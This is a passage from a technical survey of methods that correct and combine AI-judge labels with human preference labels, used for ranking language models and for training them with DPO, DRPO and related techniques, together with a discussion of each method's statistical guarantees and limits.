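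Developers can use the corrected win rates in a voting rule. If the win rates are accurate, the maximal lottery has a distortion of at most 2.53 when β = 5, under the noise model of Gölz and colleagues. A better judge reduces the number of people needed to reach this bound, but even a perfect judge doesn't lower it.

### Ranking language models

The method suits rankings of language models because AI judgements can cheaply supplement scarce human votes. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) combined Chatbot Arena votes with judgements by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 to estimate how often each model beats a randomly chosen rival. This is the model's Borda score when all rivals are equally likely to be chosen.

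Their method gives each model a range of possible positions, called a rank-set. If one of ten models is clearly worse than two others and clearly better than three, its rank-set is 3 to 7. When the samples are large, all the rank-sets contain the true positions with a probability that the user chooses, such as 95%. Rank-sets from the AI judges alone often contradicted the human votes, and the corrected ones were more likely to contain the true ranking.

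#### When the platform chooses the pairs

Human votes alone can leave rankings very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) had a rank-set from 1 to 29 in October 2026.

Arena also violates the random sampling condition, because it uses earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. If preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the fitted scores depend on which pairs appear most often. The new method, PP-Rank, therefore divides the contribution of each vote by the probability that the platform would choose that pair. It also gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of models, so the judge can count for more in comparisons it predicts well.

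The main experiment used ten language models, about 64,000 prompts and the average score of ten AI judges. Each run had 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts with AI judgements only. In the standard setting, the platform chose a pair from the current top five models 90% of the time and a pair from all ten otherwise. Each pair from the top five therefore had a 9.2% chance of selection and every other pair 0.22%, so a vote on one of the other pairs counted about 40 times as much as a vote on a top-five pair.

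The next table shows how often a 90% interval contained the true difference between two models, for whichever of the 45 pairs had the worst result.

| How the platform chooses pairs | PPI++ | PP-Rank | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the top five models | 0% | 88% | 36% |
| Mostly between models with close scores | 0% | 88% | 33% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 86% | 87% | 30% |
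| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 17% | 88% | 34% |

The last column compares PP-Rank with the same weighting applied to the votes alone. A 36% reduction is roughly equivalent to adding 5,600 votes. PPI++ works under the 2024 rule because that rule chooses all pairs about equally often.

In another test, the platform concentrated on pairs that could help decide which model was best. Votes alone established the best model in 52% of runs with these pairs, compared with 38% with randomly chosen pairs. PP-Rank established it in 74% of runs with the targeted pairs.

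The "votes" in these experiments came from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, which always picks the answer it scores higher, or a tie if the scores are close. Real people are less predictable, so AI judges would probably help less with real votes.

A good judge can also reduce the cost of collecting votes. In a simulation with four models, a judge that knew the exact win probabilities let the platform choose expensive models less often, cutting costs by 53% at about the same precision. An equal mixture of this judge and a worthless one saved 14%. Sargent and colleagues also prove that people must keep voting on every pair. If the probability of choosing a pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can improve at the usual pace as votes accumulate, even with an AI judge.

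#### A test with search engines

In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) used the tuned correction to evaluate search systems by the share of relevant products among their top four results. With human labels for 30 queries, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements on 60,000 queries lowered it to 3.50, about the same as having 48 human-labelled queries alone. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku lowered it to 3.86 and cost $79 instead of $946. Using only 3,000 AI-judged queries gave almost the same precision as using all 60,000.

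The method then ranked three versions of a commercial search system from 100 human labels and 8,400 AI judgements. Without correction, the AI judge overrated all three and couldn't distinguish them. A live test with customers confirmed the corrected ranking, and the top-ranked version raised daily sales by about 4%. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since a random ordering of three versions would be right one time in six.

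### Correcting the training loss

The same correction works for training because a training loss is an average over pairs. For DPO, developers can calculate the loss with AI labels on a large set and subtract the average error in the loss on pairs that people have also labeled:

$$L = L^{\text{AI}}_{N}-\left(L^{\text{AI}}_{n}-L^{\text{human}}_{n}\right).$$

If the human-labeled pairs are a random sample, the expected value of L for any fixed policy equals the loss that would result if humans labeled every pair.

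Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, applied this to models that generate images. They show that the corrected loss is equivalent to ordinary DPO with modified labels. Pairs without a human label keep the AI label f. If a person has chosen z, the label becomes

$$f+\frac{n_{\text{all}}}{n}\,(z-f),$$

where n_all is the total number of pairs. With 500 human-labeled pairs among 10,500, the factor is 21. If the AI judge's label is 1 and the person's is 0, the new label is 1 − 21 = −20. This single pair pushes training away from the judge's choice strongly enough to represent 20 similar mistakes that nobody checked.

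Such extreme labels can make training unstable. With a label of −20, the loss on that pair falls without limit as the model becomes more certain of the person's choice. A large model could memorize the human-labeled pairs instead of learning what kind of mistake the judge makes. This can happen even with an unbiased loss, so developers may still need to lower the correction's weight or stop training early.

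*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to cases where the answers people compared come from a different source than the AI-labeled ones. It weights each human-labeled pair by how much more common its two answers are in the AI-labeled data. If each answer is three times as common there, the pair counts nine times. The paper also proposes a method that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model and has the lowest possible variance in large samples.

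Both papers report results close to those from training on human labels for the whole dataset, and Pham and colleagues' results were sometimes slightly better. Xia and colleagues tested their methods on movie reviews, summaries and short dialogues. Both corrections assume the human sample has already been chosen, so they don't address which pairs people should label.

### Doubly robust alignment

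Developers often train on comparisons between answers without knowing exactly where the answers came from. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). It uses two estimated models, only one of which has to be right. The first is a preference model ĝ, which predicts the probability that a person will prefer one answer to another and can come from a reward model. The second estimates the reference policy, which here means the policy that generated the compared answers.

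DRPO looks for a policy π whose answers people prefer to those of the reference policy, with the usual penalty on the KL divergence. For two answers Y₁ and Y₂ to the same prompt, let Z be 1 if the person preferred Y₁ and 0 otherwise. The method estimates the win rate of π by averaging the following expression over the data:

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,Y_1)+\hat g(y,Y_2)\big]+\frac12\left(\frac{\pi(Y_1)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_1)}-\frac{\pi(Y_2)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_2)}\right)\big(Z-\hat g(Y_1,Y_2)\big).$$

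The first half of the estimator is the preference model's prediction. The second half corrects that prediction using the model's errors on real comparisons, with more weight on answers that π would produce more often than the reference policy would. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) also describes the weighting in such estimators as a bias correction for a model of outcomes.

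If the preference model is right, its errors average to zero and the weights don't matter. If the reference policy is right, the weights convert the errors on the observed answers into errors on π's answers, and subtracting these errors removes the bias.

When the preference model and the assumed reference policy are both wrong, their errors multiply. In a small example, the reference policy gives answers a and b half the time each, π always gives a, and people prefer a to b 80% of the time. Counting a comparison of a with itself as half a win, π has a win rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. A preference model that predicts 60% instead of 80% puts the win rate at 0.55. With the right reference policy, the correction adds the missing 0.10. If developers wrongly believe that the reference policy gives a only 40% of the time, the weights are 25% too high. The correction is then 0.125 and the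 estimate 0.675, which leaves an error of 0.025, or 25% of the preference model's error of 0.10.

DRPO has a theoretical advantage over standard methods. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the proven upper bound on the loss from ordinary RLHF grows with the error in the reward model, and the bound for DPO grows with the error in the reference policy. The bound for DRPO depends only on the product of these two errors, apart from the effects of limited data and the KL penalty.

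These theorems assume that no answer is vastly more common under π than under the reference policy. If π gives an answer a thousand times as often, a single human comparison involving it gets a weight of about a thousand. Xu and colleagues cap the weights to keep training stable, which reintroduces some of the bias. The correction is thus least reliable for the unusual answers that strong optimization finds, and reward models tend to make their worst errors on those same answers.

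#### Experiments

In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues tested the estimate of a trained policy's win rate on generated movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of people. The true win rate was 0.681. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference policy wrong by using the language model from before it had learned to write reviews. Over 500 simulations, the error was much smaller when at least one of the two was right. When both were wrong, the estimate hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons.

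They then trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. The available reference policy was wrong for these data because its developers had trained it on only a filtered subset. A GPT-4o judge preferred DRPO's summaries to those of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and to those of DPO. Against seven other methods, DRPO won between 57.5% and 98.5% of the comparisons.

The results for dialogue were less clear. With a Bradley-Terry preference model, DRPO won 57% of comparisons with PPO and did about as well as DPO. A more flexible preference model gave better results on prompts from the same dataset. On a general benchmark, DRPO only matched the versions of DPO designed for noisy labels. All these training results depend on AI judges, so they could contain the kind of bias the method is meant to remove. Researchers could correct the results with a random sample of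 human comparisons.

### Correcting estimates of strength

When the human data are comparisons, all these methods converge to what people would choose. They can correct the judge's errors, but they can't recover how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the 25%/75% example, they would still favor y, although x has the higher average value.

This changes if the human sample contains numerical values, because Y in the estimator can be any number. Suppose randomly chosen users state how much more they value x than y, and their answers average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.52. A little over 100 users are then typically enough for a 95% interval that excludes zero. If a judge's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with these answers and there are plenty of judged cases, about 67 users are enough.

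Reliable estimates of average value also limit the loss from choosing the option with the highest estimate. If every estimate is within e of the truth, that option is at most 2e worse than the best. Suppose 500 random users rate ten options from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each option. With a probability of about 95%, all ten averages are within 0.038 of the truth. If the best option has an average value of 0.6, the chosen one averages at least 0.525, so the best is at most 1.14 times as good. Adding a model judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the users' ratings would lower this ratio to about 1.11.

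These numbers hold only if ratings mean the same thing for everyone. Otherwise, a larger random sample would only estimate the wrong average more precisely.

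## Training experiments that mix human and model labels

Statistical correction needs a random sample of human labels, but most of those labels confirm verdicts that were already right. If an AI judge mislabels 25% of pairs and people relabel a random 6%, they correct only 1.5% of the dataset. Several research teams have therefore tried to direct human labels to the pairs where they help most, or to train a small model that extends them to other pairs. In most of these experiments, the researchers simulated human labelling by revealing a dataset's existing labels for the selected pairs.

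### Predicting which mix will work best

Miranda and co-authors first posted their method, Hybrid Preferences, in 2024. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on each of several candidate mixes of human and AI labels, then uses those predictions to select a mix. The selected mix determines which comparisons go to people and which go to the AI judge.

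This approach tries to improve the finished reward model's performance rather than maximize the number of correct labels. The two goals can differ because a wrong label does little harm if the reward model can learn the correct preference from many similar pairs. But the approach depends entirely on its predictions, which may not hold for an AI judge that makes different mistakes. Miranda and co-authors tested the resulting reward models directly and in best-of-n sampling, but left open whether the benefits carry over to DPO or reinforcement learning.

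### Sending people the labels that a reward model contradicts

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for wrong AI labels by checking which ones a reward model fails to learn. Labels that follow a common pattern reinforce each other in training. An isolated mistake conflicts with that pattern, so the trained model's prediction tends to differ from the mistaken label.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from these labels.
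2. The method sorts the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the answer that GPT-4o chose.
3. At the bottom of the list, where the reward model strongly prefers the other answer, the method reverses GPT-4o's label without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above these.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated several times, and from the AI labels that the old reward model agreed with most. The doubtful pairs that nobody has checked are left out.

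After about five rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO.

The experiments used Anthropic's dialogue data and TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. For dialogue, agreement with the human labels on separate test data was 74.7% for GPT-4o and 89.6% for the reward model, with human labels for 6% of the dataset. For summaries, agreement was 78.8% for GPT-4o and 88.0% for the reward model, with human labels for 7% of the dataset. The method used only a random quarter of each dataset, so people labelled roughly a quarter of the pairs it used.

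The next table shows how often an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the DPO-trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training.

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

These results don't isolate the effect of targeting. In the second row, the human labels replaced AI labels in the DPO data. In the third, they also went through filtering, repetition and relabelling by the final reward model. In Xu and colleagues' test on the dialogue data, agreement after five rounds was 75.7% without any human labels, 75.8% with targeting but no filtering or repetition, and 87.7% with the full method. Targeting therefore added almost nothing until the method removed doubtful AI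 labels and gave the human labels more weight. A baseline with randomly chosen pairs and the same further processing would show how much the choice of pairs contributes.

A related approach replaces people with a stronger model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a fast reward model during reinforcement learning and sends the cases where that model is uncertain to a slower AI judge. The judge can't correct mistakes that it also makes.

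### Spreading a few human labels over many pairs

A small set of human labels can also train a model to label everything else. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, do this with a language model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. They feed the language model each labelled answer and record its activations h from the middle layers at the last word. They then fit a linear probe, which is a simple classifier of the form

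$$f(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

to distinguish chosen from rejected answers. For each unlabelled pair, the answer with the higher f becomes the preferred one. The probe learns from 500 human-labelled pairs, labels up to 50,000 others, and the language model then trains on those.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, the probe agrees with 57–62% of human labels, close to the 63% agreement between annotators that the dataset's developers reported. Small language models asked which answer was better did no better than chance, so the activations contain information that the models' verdicts don't reflect.

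An AI judge then compared the model trained on the probe's labels with models trained directly on different numbers of human labels. These are the results on 500 prompts for the largest model, Qwen 3 14B, trained with DPO.

| Human labels for direct training | Probe-labelled model wins | Directly trained model wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.0% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| 1,000 | 47.4% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
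| 2,500 | 35.4% | 56.4% | 8.2% |
| 5,000 | 36.2% | 57.4% | 6.4% |
| 50,000 | 31.6% | 65.6% | 2.8% |

The 500 labels were therefore as useful as somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels used directly, and the crossover was in the same range for the four smaller models.

The probe-labelled Qwen 3 14B beat a model trained on 50,000 random labels by only 47.6% to 42.6%, a difference within the sampling error for 500 prompts. The margins for the other four models were similar, and the smallest model lost. Some of the advantage over direct training may therefore come from using 50,000 pairs of answers instead of 500, regardless of their labels.

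Galatolo and Beloucif recommend IPO, a variant of DPO whose loss is less prone to overfitting, because it tolerates wrong labels better. On the dialogue data, IPO models with probe labels often matched or beat those with 50,000 human labels. But on the two other datasets, random labels beat probe labels under IPO for all five models, usually by a wide margin. The information in the probe's labels therefore does not explain why IPO was competitive on those two datasets.

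#### Weighting labels by confidence

A small language model can take the place of the probe. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports that labels from a model with only 125 million parameters can match or exceed human labels as training data. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, add a weight to each of these labels. They fit a small reward model to 20–30% of the human labels and let it label the remaining pairs. If it scores the answers r⁺ and r⁻, the pair's weight in training is

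$$C = 2\left(\sigma(r^+-r^-)-\tfrac12\right).$$

A pair with a predicted win rate of 55% gets a weight of 0.10, and one with 95% gets 0.90. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a larger model trained this way did better than one trained on human labels for the same pairs, even when the small model had learned from only 20% of the dataset. A third model, an existing reward model, rated the answers. Each result comes from a single training run.

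#### People as guides for AI judges

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels mainly as a test set, and very few of them enter the training data. When the reward model gets a human-labelled pair wrong, the system looks for up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. When the model gets a pair right, the system looks for 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It looks for four pairs if p is 60% and one if p is 95%. A group of language models labels these pairs after seeing similar human-labelled examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs, and an automatic stage extended the training set to 26 million. The developers report that removing the human annotation made the reward models worse.

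### Choosing whose preferences to check

An AI judge trained on mainstream preferences may predict other people's preferences poorly. Galatolo and Beloucif found a sign of this in PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In the activations of a pretrained language model, the average chosen answer was clearly separate from the average rejected one. After the model's developers trained it on preference data, the difference was much smaller or gone.

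Ding and colleagues designed a method, WAPA, that takes such differences into account. Each simulated person, or persona, has a written profile, and a language model with 4 billion parameters predicts the probability p̂ that the persona prefers the first of two answers. Three larger models make the same prediction, with an average of μ̂. If μ̂ were the true probability, the small model's expected squared error would be

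$$s=\hat\mu\,(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\hat\mu)\,\hat p^{\,2}.$$

The method requests true labels for the pairs with high s. If the small model predicts 90% and the larger ones predict 20%, s is 0.65. If the small model predicts 50%, s is only 0.25, so a confident prediction that differs from the larger models' predictions takes priority over an uncertain one. The true labels replace the small model's predictions for the selected pairs, and the remaining pairs keep its predicted probabilities as training labels.

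The method can also favor personas whose preferences the current labels represent badly. Each persona has a score, which is 100% minus the average squared error of its labels. In one setting, a label for a persona with a score of 77% counted about 1.6 times as much as an equally informative label for a persona with a score of 87%.

Models trained with true labels for 20% of the pairs closed much of the gap between models trained only on AI labels and those trained only on true labels.

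| How the method chooses the 20% | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Where the small model is least certain | 40–49% |
| BAL-PM, an earlier method that combines disagreement between models with varied prompts | 50–59% |
| WAPA | 75–86% |

The whole gap is small, probably one or two percentage points, given that WAPA's lead over BAL-PM is 0.3–0.5 points. For the tenth of personas with the worst predictions, the lead was 0.7–1.3 points. Changing how the method prioritized personas moved the results after training by at most 0.13 points in the two datasets tested. The true labels in these experiments were also synthetic.

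### Mixing without targeting

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, asked how to split a fixed budget between human-labelled and fully synthetic pairs. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 and a fully synthetic one costs one or two cents. For dialogue, $13,000 buys 9,500 human-labelled pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones if 95% of the money is spent on human-labelled pairs, or 9,900 and about 12,700 if 99% is.

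Across three language models and two tasks, no mix of human and synthetic data had a higher average win rate than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on summarization, the mixes won 52–56% of comparisons with reference summaries. Human data alone reached at most 59%, and synthetic data alone reached at most 72%.

This is weak evidence against mixing labels, because the synthetic pairs also had different prompts, and a small language model wrote their answers. A mix therefore combined two writing styles as well as two kinds of label. The synthetic result was also the best of five budgets, which gives it an advantage over any single mix. Banerjee and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether a small number of targeted human labels would do better.

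### What the mixing rules have in common with trust parameters

The share of AI labels in a training set gives no protection comparable to that of the trust parameters δ and λ in the hybrid voting rules, even though it looks similar to them.

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer x to answer y, and a misleading AI judge always picks y. If people label a random 20% of the comparisons and the judge labels the rest, x wins only 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all labels, and the trained model learns to prefer y. People would have to label more than 62.5% of the comparisons for x to win a majority. Mixing the final policies instead of the labels would be safer. A system that followed the judge's choice 80% of the time and the human majority otherwise would still give x in 20% of cases. Training on pooled labels can push x below that share, because it favors the answer that wins more labels.

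If human labels override the judge wherever they exist, the judge has no influence on pairs that a person has labelled and fully determines the label for every other pair. With δ = 1/3, by contrast, a two-thirds majority can overrule the prediction in any decision.

| Rule | Where the AI label counts most | Mistakes it can miss | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | Equally everywhere | Any that outnumber the human labels | None without statistical correction |
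| Routing by expected benefit | Where human labels would add little, according to the predictions | Those the predictions don't anticipate | None known |
| Routing by disagreement (RLTHF) | Where the reward model agrees with it | Systematic ones that the reward model has learned | None |
| Weighting by confidence | Where the labelling model is confident | Confident ones, which also get the most weight | None |
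| Override by estimated error (WAPA) | Where larger models agree with it | Those the larger models share | Best choice of pairs if the error estimates are right |

Targeting can miss systematic errors by the AI judge. If GPT-4o always preferred longer answers, a reward model trained on its labels would learn to do the same. The two would agree on those pairs, so targeting would not send them to people. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues also asked people about a sample of fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, all from the group where the two models agree most. This would reveal a general failure of the AI judge, but probably not one confined to a few types of prompt.

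Random selection is less efficient, but it guarantees that the estimated win rate is right on average once developers subtract the judge's average error. In the example with the misleading judge, the corrected win rate for x would be close to 80% even with a small human sample. Targeted selection breaks this correction unless every pair has a known chance of being labeled by a person. Developers could combine the benefits of both methods by reserving some human labels for random checks. With 1,000 random checks, a type of prompt that makes up 5% of the data would get about 50, enough to notice that the judge is usually wrong about it.

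*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a budget can be divided adaptively between true labels and human preferences over AI outputs without losing robustness. The method still performs well if its auxiliary models are poor. However, the proof concerns statistical estimates and doesn't extend to a language model trained on the labels.

### How far to trust the results

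Most of these results depend on one model scoring another model's answers. If the scoring model shares a bias with the model that supplied the labels, training on that bias raises the score. People checked some of the results, but on a small scale.

| Study | Human evaluation |
|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 13 raters, 128 rankings of answers |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | Four annotators, 250 pairs of answers |
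| Banerjee and colleagues | Two of the authors, 50 comparisons per task |

The raters in the first study didn't know which method produced each answer. On average, they ranked WAPA's answers about as high as those from training on true labels only (2.30 and 2.31 out of 4, where 1 is best), but WAPA got fewer of the first places (27% compared with 38%). They judged whether an answer suited a person described in a written profile, rather than themselves. In the second study, the annotators confirmed the AI judge's overall pattern for three combinations of model and training method. In the third study, the AI judge agreed with each author 66–78% of the time, about as often as the authors agreed with each other.

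The human labels are also imperfect. Banerjee and colleagues found that training on preferences inferred from Reddit scores made all three language models worse at dialogue. Even careful annotators disagree most on the pairs that targeting selects. In a test on grammar corrections, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) found that four annotators reached a consensus on 62% of the 50 pairs where three AI judges were unanimous and 38% of the 50 pairs where the judges were split.

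These methods therefore rely most on a single human label where it is least reliable. *CropReward* (2026), a reward model for cropping photos, addresses this by varying the number of annotators. Five AI judges first voted on each of 106,995 pairs of crops. Two people then labelled a pair if the judges were unanimous, four if the most common verdict was two or three votes ahead of the next, and six if the vote was closer. Even with extra labels, the majority preference on a contested pair remains uncertain. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a single label matches the majority 60% of the time, and the majority of five labels does so only 68% of the time. But several labels can show that people are divided, which a single label can't.

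#### Better than human labels

Two of the studies report that a mix with few human labels beats human labels alone. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noise, which is plausible. If each annotator agrees with the majority 75% of the time, a model that predicts the majority correctly 85% of the time gives cleaner labels than any one annotator.

The test data may also have been unusually clean. After relabelling the full dialogue dataset, the RLTHF reward model agreed with 91.8% of the human test labels. With 63% agreement between annotators, even a perfect model of the majority could match at most about 76% of individual votes. The test labels were therefore probably much more consistent than raw votes, on which the method might do worse.

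Removing noise also removes what minority choices show about the strength of a preference. In the 25%/75% example, x wins 45% of the human comparisons. A model that labels every pair with the majority's choice reduces x's share to zero, so a near tie looks like unanimous support for y. Confidence weighting preserves more of the split by giving the pair a weight of only 0.10, and WAPA preserves it by training on probabilities.

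### Average value and misleading models

None of these experiments measures the average value of a model's answers to users who disagree. The work by Ding and colleagues comes closest, because it reports results for each persona, including the worst-off tenth. But it measures utility by how accurately the model predicts each persona's choices, and even perfect predictions might not show whether one persona's strong objection outweighs the mild preferences of three others.

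None of the reported results come from a test with a deliberately misleading reward model. Galatolo and Beloucif used random labels, which carry no information about preferences but don't push training in a wrong direction. Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o mini, which lowered the initial accuracy by 2.6 percentage points for dialogue and 5.6 for summaries. With human labels for 10% of the data, the difference almost disappeared. This shows that the method can make up for a somewhat less accurate judge of the same family. A harder test would reverse the AI labels for one type of prompt, for example all medical questions, and measure how many of those pairs are sent to a person for labeling and how the trained model then answers such prompts.
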